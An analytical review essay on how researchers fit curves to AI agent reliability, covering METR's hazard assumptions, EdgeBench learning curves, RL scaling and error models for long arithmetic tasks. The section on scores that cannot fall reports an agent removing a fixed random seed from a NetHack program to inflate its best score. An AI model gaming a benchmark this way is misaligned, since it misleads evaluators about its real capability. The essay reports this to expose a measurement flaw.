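
### Four experiments on a task with checkable steps

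To test the assumption, Zhao needed tasks in which every step has a known answer. The prompt gives a model a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model multiplies the latest value by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. It has to report all the values, which always stay between 0 and 9. A 24-step problem has the same starting number and list entries as the first half of a 48-step problem, so those 24 steps are identical.

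Zhao ran four experiments, each on 100 new problems with eight runs per problem at each length. Three used the open model Qwen3-8B, and one used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Problems with 24 steps were too easy for gpt-oss-20b, so Zhao tested it on 48 and 96 steps. Zhao preregistered all four experiments, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before the results existed, although the only record of this is Zhao's own dated files. Zhao measured how often a model got the shorter version's steps right in each version.

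| Experiment | Steps compared | Accuracy lost in the longer version (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | first 24 of 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication, same settings | first 24 of 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, recommended settings | first 24 of 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Decomposition, Qwen3-8B | first 24 of 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | first 48 of 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

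In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task had only 24 steps, and 573 of 800 did when it had 48, so the prefix assumption is false for this task. With the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B rarely failed on the first 18 steps. It failed on steps 19 to 24 1.8 per cent of the time when the task ended there and 13.4 per cent of the time when the task continued.

Longer tasks also come with longer lists in the prompt, and the third experiment separated the two. One version used 48-entry lists but required only the first 24 values, with an added sentence to make this clear. The net loss was 9.5 points. The longer lists accounted for a loss of 11.5 points and the request for more steps for 1.3 (with an interval from −3.5 to 5.8), while the added sentence reduced the loss by 3.3. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, but they also led the model to write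 1.42 times as much, so it isn't clear whether the errors came from finding the right entry or from the longer reasoning.

For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss, and asking for more steps clearly contributed too, adding 11.4 points. Some of the loss came from 69 long runs in which the model gave no readable answer. Even if all 69 had been correct on the shared steps, the total loss would still have been at least 22.8 points.

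The recorded steps also let us check the hazard without the prefix assumption, by comparing the two halves of the same runs. If the second half adds no more hazard than the first, the share of runs that get all 48 steps right is at least the average of p² across problems, where p is the chance of getting a problem's first 24 steps right. In the pilot the share was 49.5 percentage points below that minimum, so the hazard rose during the run for at least some problems. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. This could be because the lists were shorter again or because its earlier reasoning was no longer in the prompt.

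The estimates based on end-of-task results were too high, even though the hazard does rise. For Qwen3-8B with recommended settings, an estimator that used only whether each run finished gave a k of 7.45, while the same estimator applied to the steps within runs gave 4.20. The end-of-task interval lay above the within-run one in all five comparisons. This happened only once in 240 simulated data sets that obeyed the prefix assumption. The evidence comes from two small models doing one kind of arithmetic, which is very different from the work of a software agent, but it shows that the assumption can fail badly.

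### METR's runs reanalysed

Zhao also applied the repeated-runs method to two sets of METR's own results, one with 170 tasks and the other with 228, from the update METR (2026) released in January. The two sets share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

None of the main analyses gave a confidence interval for k entirely below 1, so the evidence for a falling hazard disappears once the estimate allows for unequal difficulty. For models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, k was often clearly above 1. GPT-5's estimate, for instance, was 3.7 in the older data and 2.2 in the newer. Because runs launched together may share faults, Zhao repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. The intervals were still above 1 for all five of these models in the older data, and for three of the five that had enough such pairs in the newer data.

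The second result is more fragile than the first. METR timed people on some tasks and estimated the human time for others. On the timed tasks alone, none of the ten models in the newer data had an interval for k entirely above 1. Correlations between runs from different batches could also have inflated k, and the available test for correlated runs has little power.

Other researchers have reached similar figures from the same data. An anonymous paper under review, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, estimates the distribution of difficulty without assuming a formula for it and also finds shapes above 1. Merlet Echavarría found that the 50% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4 if four runs in a row must succeed. Under Zhao's model that factor is 4^(1/k), which implies a k of about 1.6. This agreement shows that the calculation is sound, but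 it cannot support the prefix assumption, because all three analyses use end-of-task results. The anonymous paper acknowledges that data of this kind cannot be used to check its own version of the assumption.

A k above 1 therefore has two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as they work, for instance because errors compound. Or tasks that take people longer may be harder for agents from the first minute, by more than the extra time would suggest. Nguyen and Fithian's results give some reason to take the second explanation seriously, because they show that difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose steadily outside that range. Raising an agent's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes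 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Li and colleagues offer a possible reason why the early steps become harder. They found that models solve unrelated problems less accurately when several are in the same prompt, and suggest that models spread a limited reasoning effort over everything in the prompt. In Zhao's experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote less per item when it had more unrelated sums to do, but on longer chains it wrote more per step and still made more mistakes.

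An evaluator could test the prefix assumption on realistic tasks by recording whether each run is still on course at a checkpoint fixed in advance. The evaluator doesn't need to give the same problem at both lengths. When Zhao randomly assigned half of the problems to each length, a simple test detected the difference in all 200 splits of the replication data and in 76 per cent of splits of the decomposition data. Writing software tasks of different lengths that begin with identical work is harder. A longer task may well start with a bigger codebase or a longer specification, and METR's data contain no task at two lengths.

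## How agents improve over hours of work

METR's curve compares short tasks with long ones, so it cannot follow an agent through a single task. *EdgeBench*, the benchmark from the first section, does follow agents, because it records their scores throughout runs of 12 hours or more. The result is a learning curve with hours of work as the measure of experience. The fitted formula is again

S(t) = C / (1 + (h/t)^β)

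with C the ceiling, h the half-way time and β the steepness. If β = 1, an agent needs 81 times as long to reach 90 per cent of the ceiling as to reach 10 per cent. If β = 2, it needs nine times as long. The curve is S-shaped when the time axis is logarithmic, so the paper calls it a log-sigmoid.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 each attempted the 134 tasks three times, giving 402 curves per model. The formula fits the five models' average curves with a mean R² of 0.998. It also fits longer recordings, of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks, with an R² of at least 0.993. GPT-5.4's curve departed somewhat from the forecast based on its first 6.5 hours, perhaps because server faults interrupted its runs more often after the sixth hour.

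### Scores that cannot fall

A run's score at any time is its best result so far, so an agent that ruins its program in the seventh hour keeps its score from the sixth. This is reasonable if the user can keep the best version, but a rising curve may partly reflect luck. While building the benchmark, the researchers saw an agent remove a fixed random seed from its program for playing the game NetHack, because more variable results gave it a better chance of one very high score. Its 311 submissions had a best score of 1,501 and a mean of 484. The researchers revised or dropped the tasks where they found such tricks, but the best of many attempts always partly reflects luck.

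This way of scoring also makes a high R² easier to get. No single curve can fall, so the average of 402 curves is bound to be fairly smooth.

The formula also starts every agent at zero, although agents begin with a great deal of knowledge. In one run on a gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 scored 42.8 with its first valid submission, nearly two thirds of its final score of 67.0. The formula has no parameter for a nonzero starting score, so prior knowledge shows up as a smaller h.

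In a separate analysis, *EdgeBench* chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, roughly 7 points, and measured how much each model's score rose in two hours. By this measure, learning speed increased about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5. This speed is a difference between two scores and is distinct from β, which the paper also interprets as a speed.

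### From a hidden graph to a curve

The second kind of speed comes from a theory in which a task's score consists of many small units, such as passing a test or proving a lemma. The units form a hidden graph, where a link from one unit to another means that solving the first makes the second easier. The chance that an unsolved unit is solved in the next moment is proportional to the total strength of its links from solved units. Expected progress therefore depends only on the links from solved to unsolved units.

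The next step is an approximation of a kind that physicists call mean-field. It assumes that the total strength of the crossing links depends on how much of the score is solved, and not on which units are solved. If x is the solved share, the total is proportional to x(1 − x), so

dx/du = βx(1 − x)

where u measures progress through the graph. Take ten equal units with equal links between all of them. With one unit solved, 9 links cross the frontier, with five solved 25 do, and with nine solved 9 do. Growth is therefore slow, then fast, then slow again. But if the ten units form a chain, in which each unit helps only the next, exactly one link crosses the frontier at every stage. Growth is then steady until the chain ends, and there is no S-curve.

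The last step turns u into the logarithm of time. *EdgeBench* assumes that the graph is self-similar, so each new level of difficulty multiplies the amount of graph to search by the same factor. If the factor is 2 and the agent searches at a steady rate, it must double its total time t to get one level further, so the level it reaches grows with the logarithm of t. Setting u = ln(t/h) and solving the equation gives the fitted formula.

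In this derivation, β is the speed of the frontier per level of difficulty divided by the rate at which the search grows per level. Doubling both leaves β unchanged, so even if the whole theory were true, we could not infer from β how fast an agent moves through the graph.

The theory needs several assumptions, and the experiments address few of them directly:

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
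| Solved units make other units easier to solve | A case study, and an experiment (below) that tests something weaker |
| The links are well mixed, without chains or bottlenecks | None |
| The score comes in many small units | The fit improves as the average includes more tasks, but noise alone could explain that |
| Tasks reach their halfway points at similar times | None in the paper, and scores for individual tasks suggest otherwise |
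| Tasks have similar values of β | None |
| Each level of difficulty multiplies the search by the same factor | None |
| Agents search at a steady rate | Not tested, and doubtful for GPT-5.4 because of the server faults |
| The ceiling stays fixed | Assumed for the fitted period only |

*EdgeBench* is open about this. It presents the theory as one sufficient mechanism and discusses how the log-sigmoid could fail if the assumptions do.

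### Choosing a curve by its mechanism

The case for the log-sigmoid rests heavily on theory, because the three other S-shaped curves from the first section, the log-probit, log-Gompertz and Weibull, fit the data almost as well with the same number of free parameters. The log-probit comes closest, less than a hundredth of a point behind on a scale of 100, and statisticians have known since the 1940s that its shape is nearly impossible to tell apart from the log-sigmoid's. *EdgeBench* therefore calls its choice "a mechanistic preference, not an empirical exclusion".

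The paper argues against each rival curve on the basis of the process that would produce it. A log-probit curve arises when an agent works through difficulties that follow a log-normal distribution, and the paper objects that learning depends on the path taken. That objection is about progress within one task, but the fitted curve is an average over 134 tasks, which differ in difficulty however learning proceeds within each one.

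The case against the log-Gompertz curve is that it grows explosively from a tiny start, as some tumours do, whereas an agent must first gain a foothold. But if β = 1, the log-sigmoid has no slow start either, at least in ordinary hours. The growth equation becomes

dx/dt = (1 − x)²/h

so progress is fastest at the very beginning and depends only on what remains unsolved. Fits to the published scores between two and twelve hours give β ≈ 1.0 for Opus and values below 1 for the other four models. (The toy graph on the *EdgeBench* project page also has β = 1.0.) The slow start appears only on the logarithmic axis, which stretches out the first minutes. The theory can accommodate this, since solved units could speed up the work just as the growing search slows it down, but it then relies on two unobserved effects that offset each other.

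A simpler process gives the same curve. Suppose that no unit helps any other and that the agent finds each unit at its own constant rate. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average share found after t hours is

1 − 1/(1 + t/h) = 1/(1 + h/t)

This is exactly the log-sigmoid with β = 1. It is also the power law that Murre and Chessa derived for groups of learners, rewritten to show what the agent has found instead of what remains. So the average curve for Opus is about what one would expect from a graph with no links.

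*EdgeBench* suggests that some of the curves could be distinguished by where they are steepest on the logarithmic axis. The log-sigmoid and log-probit are steepest at half the ceiling, the log-Gompertz at 37 per cent and the Weibull at 63 per cent. The test is fair in principle, but the steepest part comes very early. Opus had reached 71 per cent of its fitted ceiling after two hours. The result would also describe the average curve, which can have a different shape from the curves for individual tasks.

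### What averaging does to β

If one task is at 10 per cent of its ceiling and another is at 90 per cent, their average is 50 per cent, where x(1 − x) is 0.25. But x(1 − x) is only 0.09 for each task, so the average grows about a third as fast as a single task at 50 per cent would. The proof in *EdgeBench* avoids this problem by assuming that the tasks' midpoints line up.

Now suppose that every task follows a log-sigmoid with β = 2, but the midpoints vary according to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm of time. About two thirds of the tasks then have midpoints between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median. The average of these curves is very close to a log-sigmoid with β = 1.25, and the two differ by at most about one per cent of the ceiling. Each task climbs from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling while time grows ninefold, but the average needs roughly a thirtyfold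 increase. A researcher who fitted a log-sigmoid to the average would get an excellent R² but underestimate how fast each task improves.

A useful approximation is

1/β² ≈ 1/β_task² + 0.39σ²

where β_task is the slope of every task and σ is the standard deviation of the midpoints. A fitted β of 1 could come from tasks with a slope of 1 and identical midpoints, or from tasks with a slope of 2 and a σ of about 1.4. It could even come from tasks that each jump once from zero to their final score, with a σ of about 1.6. In that last case β describes only how much the times of the jumps vary.

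The tasks' real midpoints probably vary a lot. ByteDance Seed has published scores over time for the 51 tasks it released, with Opus results for 50 of them. After two hours, Opus had reached at least 90 per cent of its 12-hour score on 14 of these 50 tasks, and less than half on 11. Between the second and twelfth hours, its score rose from 72.5 to 74.0 on a vehicle-routing task and from 4.3 to 16.8 on a task requiring a machine-checked proof of Carleson's theorem. If both tasks followed the formula with β = 1, their midpoints would be about 3 minutes and 17 hours respectively. Some of the difference must come from what Opus already knew about routing, but the fitted curve doesn't separate out the effect of that knowledge.

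### One long run against six short ones

*EdgeBench* used Opus on 17 tasks to test whether agents build on their earlier work or just benefit from more tries. In one condition, the agent worked continuously for 12 hours. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting afresh each time, and kept only its best result. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts averaged 36.1.

This is good evidence that what the agent carries forward is useful. It counts against the idea that more time only allows more attempts at the whole task. It doesn't show that solving some units helps the agent solve others, because restarting also discards the units already solved.

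Suppose a task has 100 units worth one point each, no unit helps with any other, and the agent has a 40 per cent chance of finding each unsolved unit in any two hours. A continuous twelve-hour run would end with about 95 points. Six fresh two-hour attempts would score about 40 each, and the best of them about 46. The continuous run wins even though the graph has no links. Its expected score follows an exponential, which is a special case of the Weibull curve. A win for continuous work is therefore no reason to reject the Weibull curve, although *EdgeBench* cites the experiment as one.

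Another experiment varied Opus's context window, the amount of text it could keep in view. On 42 tasks, Opus scored 5.8 points higher with a window of one million tokens than with one of 200,000 after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve. With the values fitted to Opus's overall scores, if the shorter window had only delayed the midpoint, the gap would have shrunk to about 2 points by the twelfth hour. If it had only lowered the ceiling, the gap would have grown to between 7 and 8 points, and if it had only lowered β, to more than 8. If the 42 tasks resemble the full set, no single parameter accounts for the change, which would make it harder to match each parameter to a separate ability.

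### Sigmoids in reinforcement learning

Researchers fit the same kind of curve to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that changes a model's weights so that it gives more of the answers that earn a reward. Here the measure of experience is the computing power spent on training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compare a log-sigmoid, which they take from earlier work by Khatri and colleagues, with a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

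R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (m/X)^B)

R = R₀ + b·ln(X/X₀)

X is the compute and R is the score. R₀ is the score before training, A the ceiling, m the midpoint and B the steepness. In the second formula, b is the slope and X₀ is the compute at which the line passes through R₀. Unlike the *EdgeBench* formula, the log-sigmoid here accounts for what the model could do before training.

They trained one version of the open model Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems and another on mathematics and code, fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, and then continued training to step 350. Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas often fitted almost equally well. For the mathematics version on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the R² values were 0.981 and 0.982. After step 200, the formulas' predictions diverged. The mathematics version stayed closer to the straight line,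 while the version with code levelled off on several tests, as the log-sigmoid predicted.

The fitted values were often unstable. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the version trained with code had a fitted ceiling of 48.5 per cent when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0 per cent when they counted training steps. A real limit on the model's ability shouldn't depend on which measure they use. For the mathematics version, the fitted midpoint on the same test was more than a million GPU-hours, though the fitted range covered only a few thousand. Cheng and colleagues write that the coefficients "describe local score trends", and they do not treat the fitted ceilings as long-run limits.

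Cheng and colleagues also have a theory, in which a model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and training shifts the odds among strategies. Some separate evidence supports this. In 16 answers to each of 240 questions, the model used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question before the mathematics training and 2.66 after it. They derive both the log-sigmoid and the straight line from a simplified version of the theory, as approximations over a limited range of compute. The same mechanism can therefore justify two formulas, and neither B nor b has to equal any quantity inside the model.

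*EdgeBench* has an advantage here because its recordings include the part where the curve bends, and the straight line fits them badly. But using its derivation to choose a curve has the same weakness, because showing that a mechanism would produce a log-sigmoid doesn't show that it produced the one in the data.

### Observations that would test the graph

The central claim is that solved units speed up work on the others, and a researcher could test this with two groups of agents. The first group would start with working solutions to a random half of a task's units. The second would get a version of the task with those units removed, so both groups would have the same amount left to do. Some *EdgeBench* tasks report a result for each hidden test, which should make it possible to record when an agent solves each unit. The first group should solve the remaining units faster if the claim is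 right, but at about the same rate as the second if agents find units independently.

Artificial tasks would allow a stricter test, because the researcher could choose how the units are linked. The same number of units could form a chain, a densely linked network or a set with no links. The theory predicts different curves for these arrangements, so a log-sigmoid with the same β for all three would be strong evidence against it.

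The existing runs could show how much of β comes from averaging. A researcher could estimate each task's midpoint from one run, shift the other two runs by that amount and average them again. Using the same run for both steps would line up random jumps and make the averaged curve look too steep. β should barely change if the tasks' midpoints are close together. A substantial rise would mean that the original value partly measured how much the tasks differ in timing.

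## Error rates on long repetitive tasks

Nobody can list the hidden units of an *EdgeBench* task, so a theory about those units is hard to check. Adding two long numbers is easier to study, because researchers know every step and a longer problem only needs more of the same steps. As the problems get longer, language models' accuracy stays close to 100 per cent at first and then drops steeply. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) fits this drop with two parameters and traces both to errors in the model's attention. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also fits two parameters to such curves, but claims much less about what the parameters mean.

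### Attention errors that cross a threshold

Most language models are transformers, which produce each token by combining information from earlier tokens. A mechanism called attention sets how much weight each earlier token gets. To add two digits, a model needs only those digits and the carry. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that irrelevant tokens still get a little weight, and that their small contributions add up as problems get longer.

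They make four assumptions. They imagine a small transformer that solves the task perfectly, and assume that the real model behaves like a copy whose internal settings are slightly wrong, in the same way at every length. At each step, the copy's output vector differs from the perfect one by an error vector. They also assume that the model writes a wrong token exactly when the error vector is longer than some threshold τ, so an answer is right if no error vector is longer than τ.

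Third, they assume that this longest vector has q components at right angles to each other, and that across problems of the same length, each component follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance v. They interpret q as the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong, and expect it to be small because few tokens compete with the right one. Finally, they assume that v = σ²c^(2α), where c is the length of the problem and σ sets the amount of noise.

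The exponent α depends on how the errors combine. If 100 irrelevant tokens each contribute an error of size 1 in a random direction, the total is typically about 10. Its square grows in proportion to c, so α = 1/2. If the errors all point the same way, the total is 100 and its square grows as c², so α = 1. Raju and Netrapalli choose α = 1, partly because these tasks use only a few different tokens, such as the ten digits, so the same errors could recur.

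The accuracy a is the probability that the squares of the q components add up to less than τ²:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(s, x) is the integral of t^(s−1)·e^(−t) from 0 to x, Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity, and r = qσ²/τ². With α = 1, rc² is the average squared length of the error vector divided by the squared threshold, so accuracy drops steeply around c = 1/√r.

If q = 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 0.98 at c = 50, 0.63 at c = 100 and 0.22 at c = 200. A constant hazard with the same accuracy at c = 100 would give 0.80 at c = 50 and 0.40 at c = 200. The threshold explains the difference, since small errors have no effect until they add up to a large one.

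For very long problems, x = q/(2rc^(2α)) is close to zero, so e^(−t) is close to 1 over the whole range of the integral. The integral is then approximately that of t^(q/2−1), which is proportional to x^(q/2), so accuracy falls as c^(−αq). The main text of the paper has c^(−2αq), but the expansion in its appendix agrees with c^(−αq). In the example, doubling the length should eventually cut accuracy to a quarter, and accuracy falls from 0.061 at c = 400 to 0.016 at c = 800.

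### Tests, a failure and a better prompt

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, repeatedly multiplying and adding, choosing the non-adjacent list entries with the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, multiplication, and three kinds of addition. The formula matched most of the 24 curves well, though it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short list reversals.

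Raju and Netrapalli put an explicit procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models did not have to work out a solution, and accuracy still dropped. This is good evidence that planning was not the main difficulty, whichever formula describes the curve. Other researchers had interpreted the drop as a collapse of reasoning.

The formula failed completely for Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro used different methods at different lengths, which would violate their first assumption. They wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and spelled out a procedure for lists of digits, and the formula then fitted all three models. But Pro's fitted q was 0.56, which can't be a literal count of the directions in which a model can go wrong. They allow q to vary when some directions are noisier than others, but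 the usual way of converting unequal directions into an equivalent number of equal ones never gives less than one.

They also used the theory to design a multiplication prompt. If attention strays to the wrong digits, labeling each digit should help, so they told Flash to rewrite the numbers as polynomials, with a power of x marking each digit's place. The fitted r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038. By the fitted values, the length at which Flash solved half the problems rose from about 8 digits to 17, compared with 12 for Pro on the original prompt.

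This improvement is useful, but it is weak evidence about attention because the new prompt also broke the work into smaller products and told the model to check its conversions carefully. In addition, q rose from 2.5 to 4.6, though a change that only reduced noise should have left it unchanged. A fairer comparison would keep the same steps and replace the powers of x with labels that don't identify the place.

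Raju and Netrapalli compare r and q to effective parameters such as a fluid's viscosity, but acknowledge that language models lack the theory that justifies such parameters in physics. Another weakness of the comparison is that r and q, unlike viscosity, don't carry over to new conditions and need a new fit for every combination of model, task and prompt. The value of r also depends on the unit of length, since counting each digit as two steps would divide r by four.

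### Choosing a fit because its parameter makes sense

For the task of repeated multiplying and adding, Raju and Netrapalli report fits with α = 1/2 and α = 1, and the formula fits about equally well with either. α = 1/2 is slightly better for Flash and DeepSeek, and α = 1 is slightly better for Pro. The half-accuracy lengths below follow from the fitted values.

| Model | q if α = 1/2 | q if α = 1 | Half-accuracy length if α = 1/2 | Half-accuracy length if α = 1 |
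|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 13.9 | 105 | 104 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 52 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.7 | 1.0 | 190 | 196 |

The two parameters trade off because the steepness of the drop depends mainly on α²q, so halving α and quadrupling q leaves it about the same. The far tail depends on αq instead and could in principle separate the two parameters, but hardly any answers there are right. At length 200, the two DeepSeek fits predict accuracies of 1.3 and 1.9 per cent, or about three and four correct answers out of 200.

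Raju and Netrapalli settle on α = 1 because it gives values of q that they can interpret. Every number in this task lies between −9 and 9, so there are at most 19 reasonable predictions at each step, and 53 error directions would make little sense. This is a legitimate reason to prefer a formula, and they say that the larger values may have a simple interpretation too. They also write that the small values of q give them confidence in their interpretation of it, but those values can't confirm the interpretation, because they chose α partly to make q small.

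The other tasks give a more independent check, and there the fitted q is far from the number of possible wrong digits. Binary addition has only one wrong digit at each step, yet q is between 5.2 and 9.5. In ordinary addition there are nine wrong digits, but q is only 1.5 for Flash and 2.3 for DeepSeek. Switching to α = 1/2 would probably make the binary values even larger.

A researcher could estimate the number of competitors without fitting a curve, by recording which wrong tokens get appreciable probability at each step. For DeepSeek on the task in the table, finding about three competitors would favour α = 1, and finding about nine would favour α = 1/2.

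### The accuracy cliff

Hou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the two Gemini models without tools. The models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add integers, or multiply strings of Pauli operators (symbols from quantum mechanics with a short multiplication table). The researchers usually posed 100 problems per length, ten to a prompt, and corrected their statistics for the tendency of problems in the same reply to succeed or fail together. They fitted accuracy with

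A(N) = exp(−b·N·g^(N−1))

where N is the length, b is the error rate for a single step and g is the factor by which the error rate grows with each added step. With b = 0.001 and g = 1.05, accuracy is 0.95 at N = 20, 0.58 at 50 and 0.02 at 80. If g = 1, the curve is the exponential that independent errors at a constant rate would produce. Hou and colleagues could reject that exponential on all 19 of their curves, by between 35 and 1,600 points on a version of the Akaike criterion.

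They also tried three other two-parameter formulas. The Weibull curve scored best on 14 of the 19 curves, their own formula on three, a logistic curve on two, and exp(−uN − wN²) on none. They conclude that the data don't single out any of the four formulas. That is true of the collection as a whole, but the scores count against their own formula. The Weibull curve beat it on 16 curves, and on 14 of them by more than ten points, which statisticians usually regard as strong evidence.

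Hou and colleagues keep their formula partly because it resembles the behaviour of a model from the physics of disordered magnets. In that model, each position in the answer is either right or wrong, the prompt pushes every position towards being right, and random couplings link every pair of positions. Ten positions form 45 pairs and 100 positions form 4,950, so the couplings eventually overwhelm the push. Accuracy falls off a cliff only if each coupling stays equally strong as the answer gets longer. Hou and colleagues point out that with the scaling physicists normally use, the couplings weaken with length and there is no cliff.

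Even if this theory were true, g would not reveal the strength of the couplings. Hou and colleagues computed the model's accuracy exactly for short answers and fitted their formula to the results. Under a rough approximation, raising the coupling strength from 0.5 to 0.8 with the same push should raise g from 1.65 to 3.60, but the fitted values were 1.155 and 1.145. Hou and colleagues decline to interpret the couplings as attention weights, and they say the mechanism behind the cliff is unresolved.

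They go too far in inferring from the rejected exponential that errors at different positions are correlated. Suppose each letter's chance of error is 0.0001 times the length of the whole string, and the errors are otherwise independent. A model would then get 78 per cent of 50-letter strings right, 37 per cent of 100-letter strings and 2 per cent of 200-letter strings. This produces a cliff in accuracy even though an error at one position has no effect on the others. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, longer lists made even the early steps less accurate, which suggests that something like this can happen.

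Errors that cause further errors would not explain the cliff either. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises evidence that mistakes in a model's earlier text lead to more mistakes. But a single wrong letter already fails the whole answer, so later ones can't lower this kind of accuracy any further. For a cliff, the chance of a first error has to rise. (Mistakes in hidden reasoning could contribute, since a model may correct them before it answers.)

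Counting the errors in the models' existing answers could help show whether errors are independent. If they are, wrong answers should contain about 1.4 errors on average at the length where half of the answers are right. A much higher average would show that errors cluster, although this could also happen because some strings are harder than others.

### Quantities that survive a change of formula

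The most stable result in Hou and colleagues' paper is N*, the length at which accuracy is 50 per cent. The four formulas give values of N* within 6 per cent of each other on the median curve and 15 per cent at worst. For GPT-5 on letter replacement, for example, the values range from 148 to 167. Across models and tasks, N* ranges from 7 letters for Flash with a four-letter alphabet to 344 digits for Pro on addition.

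N* is stable because the researchers measured accuracy on both sides of it, and any curve that passes close to those points must cross 50 per cent in nearly the same place. The single-step error rate b is much less certain, because models almost never fail on a single step and b has to be extrapolated using the formula. The other formulas have no growth factor g. In the table above, the half-accuracy lengths likewise change by at most 3 per cent between the two values of α, while q changes three- or fourfold. METR's 99% horizons also depended heavily on the choice of curve.

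The width of a drop in accuracy can also be measured if the data cover the drop. Hou and colleagues measured the distance between the lengths at which accuracy was 80 and 20 per cent, and found that it varied from 0.61 to 1.55 times N*. The drops therefore differ in shape as well as position, which a theory with one universal curve would have to explain.

If a fitted number stays about the same when the formula changes, it is a reliable fact about the model's behaviour, but that doesn't make it a fact about the model's internal computation. When Hou and colleagues had Pro split each Pauli problem into parts and combine the results, its half-accuracy length rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three, although the model was the same.

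Flash's results on ordinary addition show an even larger effect of the set-up. Raju and Netrapalli's fit gives a half-accuracy length of about 20 digits, while Hou and colleagues put it at 75 to 80. Hou and colleagues asked for ten sums in every prompt, which added irrelevant digits that could distract the model, so attention noise alone would predict a shorter half-accuracy length in their test. Differences in wording or settings may explain the gap. Because the length depends on the prompt and procedure as well as the model, anyone relying on it should measure it under the conditions of use.

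### Measuring attention directly

To test the attention account, a researcher would need a model with public weights, such as DeepSeek R1. At each step, the researcher could run the model twice, once normally and once with its attention restricted to the relevant tokens. The difference between the two output vectors would be an estimate of the error. The error's growth with length would give α, and the number of directions in which it varies would give q. If the account is right, wrong answers should begin when the error passes a roughly constant size, and blocking attention to irrelevant tokens should prevent many of those wrong answers.

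No published study appears to have done this for these tasks. Neither group looked inside a model, and Hou and colleagues list comparisons with attention patterns as future work. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) comes fairly close, because it compares attention heads (the units that carry out attention) on correct and wrong predictions, including in multi-digit multiplication. But it attributes the errors to competition between correct and erroneous lines of reasoning, not to noise that adds up over the context.

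Studies of other tasks do show attention spreading out or going to the wrong tokens. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that the entropy of attention in one model rose from 4.44 to 7.07 between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, equivalent to going from an even spread over 85 tokens to one over about 1,200. *When Context Changes* (2026) intervened on a small model that sometimes gave an outdated value instead of the current one. Removing the heads that promoted old values corrected 38.4 per cent of the errors, compared with 8.7 per cent for randomly chosen heads.

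*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) measured how the attention on a target token falls with length L and found a weight close to 1/(1 + k(L − 1)), where k is a constant. With k = 0.001, irrelevant tokens get 9 per cent of the attention at L = 101 and 50 per cent at L = 1,001. The attention on irrelevant tokens grows almost in proportion to length at first, which is consistent with α = 1 if the errors point the same way. But it can't exceed 100 per cent, so the growth must slow, and Raju and Netrapalli's fourth assumption can't hold at every length.

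Other studies found that attention was not the main problem. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested whether models could detect when a letter matched the one two, three or four places back. The most important heads had attended to the wrong place in only 16 per cent of missed matches at two places back, 7 per cent at three and 8 per cent at four. Often the heads attended to the right letter, but their output already pointed to the wrong answer.

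In small models that miscount repeated words, the error also seems to arise after attention. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, recovered the correct count from the models' internal activity at almost every layer. A late block outside the attention mechanism then replaced it with a fixed wrong number, and disabling that block changed the answer. The recovered count may partly reflect prompt length, which grew with the number of words, but that doesn't affect the result of disabling the block.

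Counting accuracy also drops sharply past a certain number of items. Dai and Fan examined this drop in the open model Gemma 3 27B in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. The model first miscounted at 27 items. Until then, a quantity in its internal activity rose with the count, and this pattern broke down where the answers went wrong. Dai and Fan conclude that models count with a limited supply of internal states and start guessing when it runs out. Such a limit could produce a sharp drop without any accumulation of noise, though the breakdown of the pattern doesn't by itself show why it broke down.

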